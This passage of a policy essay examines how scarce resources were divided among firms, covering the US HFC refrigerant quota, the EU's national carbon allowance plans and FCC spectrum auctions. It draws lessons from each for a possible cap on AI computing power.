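Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but can warm the climate hundreds to thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide, ton for ton. In 2016 the parties to the Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to HFCs. The United States ratified it in 2022, almost two years after Congress passed its own limits on HFCs in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act (AIM Act) of December 2020. A president who wanted a looser cap would therefore have to persuade Congress as well as deal with the treaty.

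Congress set the baseline as the average yearly quantity of HFCs from 2011 to 2013, plus 15 per cent of the 1989 level of HCFCs (an intermediate generation of refrigerants) and 0.42 per cent of the 1989 level of CFCs. The quota is 60 per cent of that baseline from 2024 to 2028 and falls to 30 per cent in 2029, 20 per cent in 2034 and 15 per cent in 2036.

EPA counts each gas in tonnes multiplied by an "exchange value" that reflects how much the gas warms the climate. One tonne of HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, uses 1,430 allowances, and one tonne of HFC-32 uses 675. A firm can therefore sell more gas from the same allocation by switching to one that warms the climate less. H100-equivalents similarly convert different chips into one unit, but they measure the chips' speed rather than their danger.

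Production and consumption have separate quotas, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. A manufacturer needs both kinds of allowance for each unit it makes, while an importer needs only consumption allowances. EPA (2025) set the 2026 quotas at 229,521,263 units for production and 181,522,990 for consumption, and the consumption quota is the one that restricts the market.

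### The order of division

*Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, submitted to the Supreme Court by the government's lawyers (Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026), sets out the order in which EPA divides the total. EPA starts with the uses that Congress named in the statute. For at least the first five years, those users must receive "the full quantity of allowances necessary", judged from projected, current and past trends. When the scheme began, EPA next set aside a small reserve for new entrants. The rest, called the general pool, goes to firms already in the market.

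Congress gave six uses priority access to HFC allowances: mission-critical military uses, etching semiconductors and cleaning the chambers used to make them, medical inhalers, fire suppression on aircraft, structural foam for boats and trailers, and defence sprays. EPA must review these uses at least every five years. In August 2025 it renewed priority for all but defence sprays, because the other five served "critical health, defense, and technology sectors", according to Inside EPA's *EPA Extends Priority Access In HFC Phasedown Program To 'Critical' Sectors* (2025).

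Most of the named users do not make or import gas themselves. They pass their allowances to a supplier, which can use them only to provide gas for that purpose. This prevents the kind of swaps that inland oil refiners used to turn their tickets into money.

Sauer and colleagues put the named uses at 5.9 per cent of the consumption quota for 2026, or about 10.7 million units. PolicyRisk's *EPA Caps HFCs for 2026 to Save the Planet, Business as Usual*, a summary of EPA's notice, lists 6,156,958.5 units for the Defense Department and 479,420.4 for the chipmaker Intel. If those figures are right, the military received more than half of the units reserved for named uses, but only 3.4 per cent of the national quota.

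EPA also holds back one million units in case inhaler makers need more during a pandemic or another health emergency. What remains after these deductions is divided by past use:

firm's share = (quota − set-asides) × firm's past use ÷ everyone's past use

A firm's past use is the average of its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. The 2026 general pool for consumption is about 181.5 − 10.7 − 1.0 = 169.8 million units. Suppose an importer averaged 15 million units in its three highest years and all eligible firms' averages added up to 300 million. Its share would be 169.8 × 15 ÷ 300, or about 8.5 million units, enough for 5,900 tonnes of HFC-134a or 12,600 tonnes of HFC-32. Companies that need gas for inhalers have until the end of April to ask for the emergency reserve, and EPA then distributes the remainder among the general pool firms in the same proportions. If nobody asked for any,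 this importer would get another 50,000 units.

The table follows that importer to 2036. It assumes that the named uses keep needing 10.7 million units, and that EPA keeps the one-million reserve and continues to divide the pool according to the same past use. EPA has not yet written a rule for 2029 onwards.

| Period | Consumption quota (million units) | Named uses as a share of the quota | General pool (million units) | Firm with 5% of past use (million units) |
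|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 181.5 | 5.9% | 169.8 | 8.5 |
| 2029–2033 | 90.8 | 11.8% | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| 2034–2035 | 60.5 | 17.7% | 48.8 | 2.4 |
| From 2036 | 45.4 | 23.6% | 33.7 | 1.7 |

The named uses receive their allowances first, so every cut to the quota comes out of the general pool. As a result, the named uses' share of the quota quadruples without any official deciding that it should.

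Allocating allowances by past use has also kept production concentrated in a few firms. EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026), a draft from July, gives the quantity of production allowances each producer used and the percentage of its allocation that this represents. Dividing the quantity by the percentage gives approximate 2025 allocations of 112 million units for Honeywell's refrigerant business (now Solstice), 49 million for Chemours, 33 million for Koura and 26 million for Arkema. Those four received about 96 per cent of the national production quota, and Solstice alone almost half.

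The producers trade allowances with each other. In 2025 Solstice transferred away a net 8.4 million production allowances, while Chemours gained 5.1 million. In any given year, most holders have not used all their allowances, and the unused ones expire on 31 December. However, a newcomer can use a holder's spare allowances only if the holder agrees to transfer them.

### Newcomers and the choice of base years

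EPA has admitted new entrants only once. Firms without the necessary history could apply to the reserve, and EPA issued allowances to successful applicants on 31 March 2022. Those firms have continued to receive allowances. One rejected applicant challenged the refusal more than 60 days after EPA's decision, and the court held that it could not hear the case. Anyone who has entered the trade since the 2022 round has had to obtain allowances from existing holders.

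The choice of base years also divided firms that were already in the market. IGas, an importer that sells refrigerant for servicing existing equipment, wanted EPA to count more recent years because its part of the trade had grown. EPA refused. It said the pandemic and supply-chain problems had distorted trade in 2020 and 2021, it had checked the older data more thoroughly, and new shares would disrupt a market that had just adjusted to the old ones. It also suspected that firms had stockpiled gas once they knew the AIM Act might pass.

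IGas replied that leaving out unusual years punished companies that had done well in them. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld EPA's choice. Judge Pan wrote that whether shares should reflect a typical market was a policy judgment for the agency, and that avoiding disruption was a sufficient reason on its own. The court didn't rule on the suspicion of stockpiling.

Old base years are hard to manipulate, but they can be badly out of date. EPA's allowances for 2027 depend on activity between 2011 and 2019. This is tolerable because the refrigerant market changes slowly, though it is unfair to growing firms. A compute rule with the same gap would give nothing to Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, and would reward companies for computing they did before large language models were important. A government dividing compute would need a recent base period, ideally one that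 ended before negotiators began discussing a cap.

### Congress's delegation to EPA

The other challenge, from Choice Refrigerants, a small Georgia company, was about whether the EPA had the right to choose the method at all. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and courts let an agency fill in the details of a law only if Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Choice argued that the AIM Act had no such principle for dividing allowances. According to Climate Case Chart's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*, Choice said that the rule had given more than 20 per cent of Choice's market share to others, including end users such as the government.

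Choice had a reasonable textual point. Congress told EPA to create an "allowance allocation and trading program" but did not say that general allowances should follow market share. Choice's first lawsuit failed in 2023 because nobody had raised the argument during the public comment period. The court rejected the argument itself in 2025. Pan reasoned that Congress had modelled the Act on the earlier CFC and HCFC programmes, which divided allowances by market share, so EPA knew what Congress intended. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026) notes that a win for Choice could have sharply limited how much authority Congress can give agencies.

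This defence would be much weaker for compute, because Congress has never divided computing power and a court could not find the missing rule in an earlier programme. Pan also repeats the Supreme Court's view that agencies need more guidance for decisions that affect the whole economy than for narrow technical ones, and she treats refrigerant allowances as a technical matter. A compute law would be safer if Congress specified the method of division, especially if it wanted a method not based on past use, such as an auction.

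### Smuggling and penalties

A cap raises the domestic price above the foreign one, which makes smuggling profitable. By the mid-1990s the American tax and the phase-out had made CFCs expensive, and smugglers brought them in through Miami and across the Mexican border. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged a San Diego man with smuggling HFCs from Mexico, the first prosecution to include charges under the AIM Act.

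EPA can also retire, revoke or withhold allowances, or ban a company from receiving or transferring them, without going to a criminal court, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Allowances and Penalties for 2025*. EPA shares revoked consumption allowances among all the other holders, so each firm gains a little when EPA catches a competitor cheating. Rival AI developers would have a similar reason to report each other if a regulator divided forfeited compute among them.

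EPA's 2021 rule would have banned disposable cylinders and required QR codes on containers so that officials could trace gas from the port to the user. The D.C. Circuit struck down both measures in 2023 because Congress had not authorised them. If a compute law relied on a register of chips or on meters built into chips, the legislature would need to authorise those explicitly.

### EPA's position in 2026

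In 2026 the Trump administration defended the quota in court but made the gases easier to use. Its May brief, by Sauer and colleagues, supported the AIM Act and EPA's division of allowances. On 26 May EPA relaxed separate rules on which refrigerants new equipment may use. Until 2032, some supermarket systems may use gases with a warming value of up to 1,400, rather than below 150 or 300, according to National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). EPA expected the changes to save $976 million, mostly for supermarkets, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026).

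Distributors and contractors who install air conditioning sued in June, objecting that EPA was increasing demand while the law kept reducing supply. Their statement, from the distributors' association HARDI (2026), cites EPA's own projection that refrigerant prices would rise 12 to 24 per cent by 2029 as a result. Eighteen state attorneys general later challenged the same rule. If the projection is right, much of the increase will go to the companies that hold free allowances, and people repairing home air conditioners will help pay for the relief given to supermarkets.

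The quota did not change, because EPA cannot issue more HFC allowances than the statute permits. It signed the 2027 allocation on 1 October 2026. EPA's *HFC Allowances* describes the same method as before, in which the agency gives priority to five uses and divides the rest according to activity between 2011 and 2019. The quota will halve in 2029, which will be a harder test.

### What a compute law could copy

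The most useful feature for defence and science is that the named uses come out of the national quota. Military refrigerant counts towards the American total, so a generous military share leaves less for other Americans but doesn't breach the treaty. A compute law could likewise give the defence ministry a share to pass to a cloud company, on condition that the company ran only defence work on it. Checking this would be harder than checking gas deliveries, because the same chips can do any kind of work.

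A legislature should be much more careful about promising to meet the full need for computing power than for inhaler propellant. The amount of propellant in an inhaler is more or less fixed, but an army or a university could always find a use for more computing power. Suppose a national allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents sets aside 15,000 for defence and 5,000 for science. A developer with 40 per cent of past use receives 40 per cent of the remaining 80,000, or 32,000. If the allowance then halves and the set-asides stay the same size, only 30,000 remain and the developer's share drops to 12,000, a cut of 62.5 per cent. If the set-asides were 15 and 5 per cent of the total, the developer would keep 16,000. A percentage ceiling on the set-asides would keep developers from bearing every cut, though it would leave some military requests unmet.

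The expiry rules are also worth copying, but with shorter periods. EPA reviews the named uses at least every five years and releases unclaimed inhaler allowances within months. Unused chip time can't be stored, so a compute office would need to release it to other users within days. EPA also treats its allowances as a privilege, not property, which makes it easier to shrink or cancel them without paying compensation. This rule would matter even more for AI developers, because without it they could claim that an agreement to reduce the national allowance had taken something they owned.

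## National carbon allowances in the European Union, 2005 to 2012

Congress set the American refrigerant quota, and one agency divided it. In the European Union, 25 governments divided carbon permits at the same time, each among its own firms, and those firms competed across borders. States under a compute agreement would be in a similar position.

### National targets and named plants

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the fifteen countries then in the EU promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 8 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. They then divided this target among themselves. Germany accepted a cut of 21 per cent and the United Kingdom 12.5 per cent, while Portugal could emit 27 per cent more.

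A 2003 directive required more than 12,000 power stations and factories to hand over one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. Every government had to write a National Allocation Plan, which set the total number of permits for 2005 to 2007 and listed how many each plant would get. Under the directive's article on the *Method of allocation*, governments had to give away at least 95 per cent of permits in that period and at least 90 per cent from 2008 to 2012. Firms could sell permits anywhere in the EU, so a permit was worth the same whichever government issued it.

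The scheme covered only part of each economy, so each government had to split its national total between the listed plants and everyone else, including drivers and households. A government that was generous to industry had to leave less for everyone else or buy emission rights abroad. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2004)500* (2004), a review of the first eight complete plans, Austria, Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands intended to buy rights to emit up to 172 million tonnes with public money, so taxpayers there would in effect pay for some of the permits that industry received free.

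### Germany's plan

The German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *National Allocation Plan for the Federal Republic of Germany 2005-2007* (2004) explains each step of Germany's division. The government allowed the country to emit 982 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year for 2005–2007, more than the 962 million that the Kyoto target would permit from 2008. After subtracting 123 million for gases other than carbon dioxide, it gave 503 million to energy and industry and 356 million to transport, households and commerce. Both groups had to emit about 0.4 per cent less than in 2000–2002. The plants in the scheme had emitted an average of 501 million tonnes a year in that period, so their budget was 499 million.

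Each existing plant then received permits equal to its average annual emissions in 2000–2002, multiplied by a "compliance factor" slightly below one. To find the factor, officials first set aside 3 million permits a year for new plants, 1.5 million to compensate for the closure of two nuclear power stations, and 1.5 million for plants that produce heat and electricity together. That left 493 million permits for plants that had emitted 501 million tonnes. If all of them had shared the shortfall, each would have received 1.6 per cent less than its past emissions.

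However, the government exempted 61 million tonnes that came from chemical processes such as making iron, and 100 million from plants that their owners had built or modernised since 1996. The remaining plants had to absorb the whole shortfall:

compliance factor = (493 − 161) ÷ (501 − 161) = 332 ÷ 340 = 0.9765

A plant that had averaged one million tonnes would get 976,500 permits a year. Three weeks later the cabinet extended the exemption for modernised plants back to 1994. This added 14 million tonnes to the exempt emissions and lowered the factor to 0.9755, so plants without the exemption would get slightly fewer permits.

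Plants that opened from 2005 could draw free permits from a reserve of 9 million for the three years. Officials calculated a new power station's share from its capacity, its expected operating hours and the emissions of the best available technology, and promised not to change that standard for 14 years. A new coal plant could get 750 grams per kilowatt-hour, while a new gas plant got what it needed, with a minimum of 365 grams. At €20 a tonne, those permits were worth €15 per megawatt-hour to the coal plant and €7.30 to the gas plant. The gas plant's lower emissions would have saved it €7.70 per megawatt-hour compared with the coal plant, but the free permits cancelled that advantage for an investor choosing which to build.

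In Germany, a firm that closed a plant stopped receiving permits for it the following year. If the firm opened a replacement in Germany that made comparable products, normally within three months, it could carry the old plant's permits over for four years. Germany gave no permits for a replacement built in another country, such as Spain. A plant that emitted less than 60 per cent of its past level also lost permits in proportion. These rules helped keep investment and jobs in Germany, but they also gave the owner of an old and dirty plant a reason to keep it running.

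### The Commission's review

The Commission, the EU's executive, could reject all or part of a plan. In July 2004 it accepted Germany's total of 1,499 million permits for the three years but objected to the rules that let officials change a firm's allocation afterwards. It argued that such changes would create uncertainty for investors and replace market decisions with administrative ones. Germany sued, and in November 2007, with eight weeks of the period left, the Court of First Instance (2007) annulled that part of the decision because the Commission had not shown that the directive forbade the adjustments.

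The reviewers were more lenient about favouritism. They concluded that the plans gave certain firms a selective advantage that could distort competition, and they could not rule out that free permits were a form of state aid. They accepted this because any aid seemed necessary to achieve the directive's environmental aim. They also accepted reserves of very different sizes for newcomers. Germany set aside 0.6 per cent of its permits, while the United Kingdom set aside 7.7 per cent, or 56.8 million permits.

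### The surplus of 2006

In spring 2006 governments published audited emissions for 2005. Plants across the EU had emitted roughly 4 per cent less than their permits allowed. German plants had emitted about 474 million tonnes, against a budget of 499 million. The price of a permit, which had reached about €30 in April, fell by more than half within weeks.

The surplus made first-period permits nearly worthless only because most governments, including Germany's, did not let firms save them for the second period. Germany refused because the saved permits would have made its Kyoto target harder to meet. First-period permits lost value during 2007 and cost a few cents by the end of the year.

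Some of the surplus came from firms that cut emissions while permits were expensive, and economists have found it hard to tell how much came from those cuts and how much from excessive allocation. The German baseline was vulnerable to exaggeration because it relied on voluntary reports from operators, who would receive more permits if they reported higher past emissions. Officials had too little time to pass a law requiring the data. A government that based compute shares on developers' own reports of last year's use would have the same problem.

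Governments also had a reason to be generous with permits. If one government added 10 million permits a year for its own plants, its firms would gain €200 million at a price of €20 each. The extra permits would increase the EU's supply of about 2.2 billion by less than half a per cent, and the resulting fall in price would be spread over every holder in the Union. A strict government would make its firms buy permits from foreign competitors. Each government could therefore gain by being generous, but the price collapsed when many of them were.

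### Why customers paid for free permits

Suppose a coal-fired power station spends €16 on coal and emits 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity. With permits at €20 a tonne, it uses up €17 of permits per megawatt-hour. The table compares a station that received its permits free with one that has to buy them.

| What the station does | Earnings per megawatt-hour with free permits | Earnings per megawatt-hour with bought permits |
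|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | €17, from selling the permits | €0 |
| Sells electricity at €30 | €30 − €16 = €14 | €30 − €16 − €17 = −€3 |
| Sells electricity at €33 | €33 − €16 = €17 | €33 − €16 − €17 = €0 |

At a price of €30, either station would be €3 better off idle, so neither will run for less than €33. If stations like these set the market price, customers pay the full value of the permits whether the owner bought them or got them free. The owner with free permits keeps the €17, which economists call a windfall profit because the firm did nothing to earn it.

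Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, estimated how much of this cost reached actual electricity prices. The pass-through rate is the rise in the electricity price caused by permits, divided by the permit cost of the plant that sets the price. They took the prices traders agreed during 2005 for delivery in 2006, subtracted the cost of fuel, and measured how closely the remainder followed the cost of permits. In Germany the rate was 60 per cent off-peak and 117 per cent at peak. In the Netherlands it was 80 per cent off-peak and 78 per cent at peak.

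A rate of 117 per cent suggests that something else was raising German prices. Sijm and colleagues point to gas, which became more expensive in 2005 and fuels the plants that set the price in some peak hours. They had assumed that only fuel and permit costs moved prices, but German electricity prices kept rising in late 2005 while permit costs were flat. The result also depended on the period studied. For Dutch peak hours, the rate was only 38 per cent when they used data only up to July.

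Sijm and colleagues also compared hourly prices on the German exchange with prices for the same hours in 2004, and concluded that generators had passed on the full cost. Generators appear to have become more cautious for a while in September 2005, when Germans were arguing publicly about whether companies should charge for permits they had received free. Overall, Sijm and colleagues estimated that generators in the two countries passed on 60 to 100 per cent of the cost. The exact figure is uncertain, but both methods and their simulations indicate that customers paid for most of the value of the free permits.

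They estimated the profits by simulating the electricity markets of Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands with permits priced at €20. The table gives the change in power companies' yearly profits, in billions of euros.

| Assumptions | From higher electricity prices | From free permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition, demand does not fall | +5.9 | +7.7 | +13.6 |
| Full competition, demand falls strongly | +1.7 | +6.3 | +8.0 |
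| Large companies use their market power, demand falls slightly | −0.1 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Large companies use their market power, demand falls strongly | −0.5 | +5.3 | +4.8 |

If companies had to buy every permit, owners of nuclear plants would still profit, because they could sell electricity at the higher price without needing permits. The German company STEAG, which burned only coal, would lose money. In the fully competitive simulation, free permits more than covered its loss.

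These estimates assume a permit price of €20, so they overstate the gains in 2007, when permits were almost worthless. They also exclude the effect of new power stations, which would reduce profits in the long run. For the Netherlands alone, Sijm and colleagues estimated windfalls of €300–600 million in a typical year. The consultancy Frontier Economics had calculated only €19 million for the four largest Dutch companies in 2005. It assumed that they had sold 90 per cent of that year's electricity earlier, when permits were cheap, and had to buy extra permits for €50 million. Audited emissions later showed that the companies had a small surplus of permits.

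Governments gave power companies free permits partly to win their support, but they gave far more than was needed to compensate the companies. Sijm and colleagues cite a study for the British government by IPA Energy Consulting, which estimated the British power sector's extra profit at £800 million a year with permits at €15. The companies emitted 157 million tonnes a year and received 134 million free permits, but according to the study they would have broken even with 45 million.

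### From national plans to one EU cap

In the second period the Commission could compare the plans with audited emissions. Rogge, Schleich and Betz (2006) found that 18 governments had proposed totals only about 3 per cent lower on average than in the first period. The Commission reduced most of the totals it reviewed, and cut Germany's from 482 million to 453 million allowances a year. Poland and Estonia challenged their cuts, and in 2009 the court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

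Some governments had also started to treat power companies more strictly than other industries. According to NS Energy's *Germany's power sector to be hit under emissions trading plan*, a draft of Germany's second plan gave power stations 85 per cent of the permits they needed and industry 98.75 per cent. This distinction was sensible because a steelmaker that raised its prices could lose customers to producers outside the EU, while a power company faced little competition from there.

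In 2009 EU legislators replaced the national totals with a single cap, which took effect in 2013 and fell every year. Power companies would normally have to buy permits at auction, although some poorer member states could keep giving them free permits for a time in return for investment in modernisation. Other industries still got free permits, but under common standards based on the cleanest tenth of plants making each product. Governments drew up lists of free permits, which the Commission checked. The European Commission (2013) found parts of the German and Czech lists incompatible with the rules.

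Past emissions still affected each government's share of the auction money. Legislators divided 88 per cent of the auctioned permits among governments mainly according to their plants' emissions in 2005, and each government kept the money from the permits it sold.

A 2023 reform made part of the remaining free permits conditional, starting with the allocations for 2026. An industrial firm required to carry out an energy audit loses 20 per cent of a plant's free permits if it does not implement the recommendations. The firm is exempt if a measure would take more than three years to pay for itself or would be disproportionately expensive, or if it has made equivalent cuts in another way. The most polluting plants in each product group face the same reduction unless they have a plan to become climate-neutral. A plant with 100,000 free permits would lose €1.4 million worth a year at an assumed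 price of €70 per permit. The audit rule is a light requirement, because it covers only investments that should soon save the firm money anyway.

### Free compute and the price of AI services

A frontier developer with free compute would have the same reason as the coal station to charge for it. In the earlier invented example, an H100 cost $2 an hour to supply and the marginal user would pay $5. Suppose a developer holds 30,000 H100-equivalents free and uses 60 per cent of them to answer customers' requests, or about 158 million chip-hours a year. It could otherwise rent out those hours at $5 each. If it passes on the whole $3 of scarcity value, its customers pay it about $470 million a year in scarcity rent. If it passes on 60 per cent, they pay about $280 million.

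A ban on renting out free compute wouldn't solve this. The developer could still use the same hour to train its next model, so it would compare what customers offered with what the training was worth. In a close race with a rival, training might be worth more than $5 an hour.

The pass-through rates for electricity may not apply to AI. AI services can come from data centres in other countries, so developers in a state with a looser allowance could undercut domestic ones and keep prices down. A developer might also sell below cost for years to win users. If officials based next year's compute on this year's sales, developers would have a reason to cut prices, because every sale would earn them future chip-hours. Sijm and colleagues list the expectation of such a rule among the reasons why power companies might not pass on the full cost of permits. But the rule would also favour whichever developer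 already had the most customers.

The British estimate suggests that a government wanting only to compensate developers for the cap could give them free compute for a minority of their commercial services and charge for the rest. Training is harder to judge, because a developer earns nothing from a new model until it goes on sale, and some models never do.

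## Radio spectrum: from hearings and lotteries to auctions

European governments turned to auctioning carbon permits after free ones had brought power companies large windfalls. American regulators had turned to auctions for radio frequencies two decades earlier, after trying three ways of giving licences away. Their auctions show how firms bid for a limited resource, including when they bid partly to keep a competitor out.

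### Coase's proposal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses all radio use outside the federal government. In 1959 it was giving licences away to the applicants it judged best, and the economist Ronald Coase proposed that it sell them to the highest bidders instead. The Supreme Court had accepted in 1943 that the government has to choose among applicants because only a limited number of stations can operate without interfering with one another.

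*Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) sets out Coase's case for selling licences. Land, labour and capital are limited too, and prices divide them among users. The government has to define clearly what each licence allows because signals can interfere, but it can then sell the licence like anything else. Broadcasters were already selling stations with their licences attached, so the licences had a market price, which went to the first holder instead of the public.

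When Coase testified at the FCC, a commissioner's first question was "is this all a big joke?" In 1962 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, commissioned a detailed plan from Coase and two colleagues, then suppressed it because it feared the political reaction. In 1977 two commissioners compared the chances of auctions to the Easter Bunny's in a horse race.

Some of this hostility came from people who would have lost influence. A broadcaster with a free licence had reason to please the officials who renewed it, and FCC staff spoke of "regulation by raised eyebrow". Hazlett and colleagues describe how Lyndon Johnson, while in Congress, used his friendships at the FCC to get his wife radio and television stations cheaply. An auction would have removed most of that leverage. A government that wanted informal influence over AI developers might resist auctions for the same reason. It could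 still attach its demands to the shares before selling them, as Coase suggested for broadcasting, and bidders would pay less for shares with costly duties.

### Hearings, first-come filing and lotteries

In the early 1920s the Secretary of Commerce gave a licence to everyone who asked and set only the frequency, place and hours. A court ruled in 1926 that he had no power to set these conditions, and stations began to interfere with each other's broadcasts. Congress declared the airwaves a public resource in 1927 and required licences to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

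From then on, when several applicants wanted the same licence, officials held a comparative hearing. Each applicant argued that it would serve the public best, and rivals could present evidence against it. In *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office, Bazelon, Beider and Moore report the main complaint, which was that the choice among applicants who met the standard often depended on small and arbitrary differences. By the FCC's count, a hearing took 720 days on average.

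If only one qualified applicant filed for a frequency, that applicant got the licence without a hearing. This first-come rule was quick and cheap, but Kummel (1996) points out in *Spectrum Bids, Bets, and Budgets* that it rewarded people who were good at finding vacant frequencies and filing for them. They had paid almost nothing, so they could afford to hold a frequency and wait for a buyer instead of building a service.

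Congress authorised lotteries in 1981 as a compromise with the Reagan administration, which wanted auctions. The FCC used them to assign many of the first mobile telephone licences, of which there were 1,468, two in each of 734 areas. It received hundreds of thousands of applications, and according to Hazlett and colleagues, an FCC warehouse collapsed under the weight of the paper. Applicants were supposed to be real telephone companies, so they bought engineering drawings and proof of experience from consultants.

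As with Krueger's import licences, it paid to enter the lottery whenever an application cost less than the chance of winning was worth. The lottery kept officials from favouring anyone, but Hazlett and colleagues still estimated the waste at $500 million to $1 billion. A group of dentists won the Cape Cod licence and soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million.

The lotteries were faster than hearings, taking 412 days on average, but companies that could use the licences then spent years buying them up one area at a time. A lottery for compute shares would probably also attract thousands of AI companies that exist only on paper, and developers would have to buy the shares from them.

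### How the auction works

In 1993 Congress, which wanted money to reduce the deficit, gave the FCC power to auction licences. The first sale, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten paging licences. The FCC next had to sell licences for a new generation of mobile phones. The usual method of selling one item after another suited these licences poorly, because a licence for one city is worth more to a company that also holds the neighbouring city, but a bidder in the first sale cannot know what the second will cost.

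The FCC adopted the simultaneous ascending auction, in which all the licences are on sale at once. Each bidder pays a deposit that sets how much it may bid for. In every round, bidders privately submit offers, each of which must beat the standing high bid by a minimum amount. The FCC then publishes the results and the next round begins. A bidder that sits out too many rounds loses part of its right to bid, which stops firms from waiting to see what others do. Bidding stays open on all the licences until a round passes with no new bids, and each winner pays its own last bid.

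The table follows an invented sale of licences for two cities, East and West, with a minimum opening bid of $15 million and a minimum raise of $5 million. Company X values the pair at $100 million but either one alone at $30 million. Y wants only East, which it values at $45 million, and Z wants only West, which it values at $38 million.

| Round | High bid on East ($ million) | High bid on West ($ million) | What happened |
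|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, 20 | Z, 20 | X bid 15 on each |
| 2 | X, 25 | X, 25 | X raised both |
| 3 | Y, 30 | Z, 30 | Y and Z replied |
| 4 | X, 35 | X, 35 | X raised both again |
| 5 | Y, 40 | X, 35 | Z stopped, since it would have had to bid 40 |
| 6 | X, 45 | X, 35 | X raised East |
| 7 | X, 45 | X, 35 | Y stopped, nobody bid and both licences closed |

X pays $80 million for the pair. West stayed open after Z stopped, so Y could have switched to it when East became expensive.

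The method can still cause a bidder that needs several items together to lose money. Suppose Z had valued West at $60 million, and X discovered this only after its own high bid on East had reached $45 million. East alone is worth $30 million to X, so winning West would add $70 million in value, and X would rather pay $60 million for it than stop. X would then pay $105 million for a pair worth $100 million. Economists call this the exposure problem. An AI developer that needs enough compute for a whole training run would have the same difficulty. The usual remedy is to accept bids on a package that the bidder wins whole or not at all.

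Blocks of compute are also more alike than licences for different cities. When items are identical, an auctioneer can use the simpler clock format. The auctioneer announces a price per block, each bidder states how many it wants, and the price rises until requests match supply.

Both formats work badly with few bidders. Suppose ten blocks are for sale and two developers each want six, valuing each block at $10 million. If neither reduces its demand, the price rises to $10 million and neither makes a profit. Without speaking to each other, they can avoid this by each asking for five from the start. At an opening price of $2 million, each then pays $10 million for blocks worth $50 million.

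Mobile companies also used their bids to signal to each other. In an auction that ended in January 1997, US West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. US West placed bids ending in 378 on Iowa licences that McLeod had been winning, and McLeod gave up on Rochester. The FCC later restricted bidders to set amounts. If only a handful of frontier developers were bidding, a compute office would need the same precaution and a high minimum price.

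The evidence favours auctions on speed and cost. The FCC's average time to grant a licence fell to 233 days under auctions. Bazelon and colleagues concluded that auctions probably cost both sides less than hearings or lotteries and arguably gave licences to the firms that valued them most, though they were less sure about one sale.

### The C block

Congress had told the FCC to make sure that small firms, rural telephone companies and businesses owned by women or minorities won some of the licences. This instruction was looser than the list of protected uses Congress later wrote into the refrigerant law, and it left the FCC to decide how to carry it out. The FCC reserved the C block, 493 licences that together covered the country, for firms below a size limit. Winners that were small enough received a 25 per cent discount. Winners paid 10 per cent in cash and owed the government the rest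 over ten years at low interest, with only the interest due for the first six years.

Bidding ended in May 1996 at $10.2 billion. Economists compare licences by price per person covered per megahertz of bandwidth. On that measure, the small firms paid $1.35 after discounts, while the large carriers had paid $0.51 for similar licences a year earlier. Bazelon and colleagues remark that competition was strong enough that the small firms' higher bids cancelled out the help they had received.

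The credit itself probably explains much of the price. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal chances. A firm paying cash would bid up to the average, $100 million. A new firm that pays 10 per cent down, and can go bankrupt if things go badly, loses only its deposit in the bad case. Ignoring interest, its expected profit at a price *p* is:

½ × (150 − *p*) − ½ × 0.1*p*

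This stays positive until *p* reaches about $136 million. The auction then tends to select whoever is most willing to take risks with the government's money.

Two winners defaulted immediately. The FCC resold their 18 licences in July 1996 for about the same amount, but by early 1997 the second-largest winner, Pocket Communications, was in bankruptcy court, owing $1.3 billion on 43 licences. Meanwhile the FCC had sold another 30 megahertz across the country at an average of $0.33, a quarter of the C block price. Potential lenders could see that the C block firms' licences had lost value.

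The largest winner was NextWave, a company founded in 1995 by a former executive of the chip designer Qualcomm. It had won 63 licences, including the one for New York, for about $4.7 billion and had paid roughly $500 million. It failed to raise the rest and filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. A bankruptcy judge cut its debt to about $1 billion, ruling that the licences had been worth no more than that when the FCC granted them, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

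In January 2000 the FCC declared NextWave's licences cancelled for non-payment, and a year later it sold them again for about $16 billion, mostly to large carriers and their partners. NextWave sued to keep them and won in an appeals court in June 2001. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling by eight votes to one in January 2003, because the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government agency to revoke a bankrupt firm's licence solely for failing to pay a debt that the bankruptcy could cancel. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory reason for demanding payment, but Justice Scalia wrote that its motive made no difference. Justice Breyer dissented, finding it odd that the government could not take back what it had sold when a private lender could.

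NextWave had built very little by then. It returned some licences in a settlement and sold the others to Cingular and Verizon in 2004 and 2005. As a result, valuable frequencies in large cities served almost no customers for about eight years, and licences reserved for small firms ended up with the biggest carriers.

Two years before the ruling, Kwerel and Strack, who both worked at the FCC, argued in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001) that a bidder's bankruptcy need not hurt the public. Investors lose money, but someone else takes over the licence and the service continues. They added that this requires clear law, so that licences do not get stuck while creditors fight. Licences were already getting stuck in this way when they wrote.

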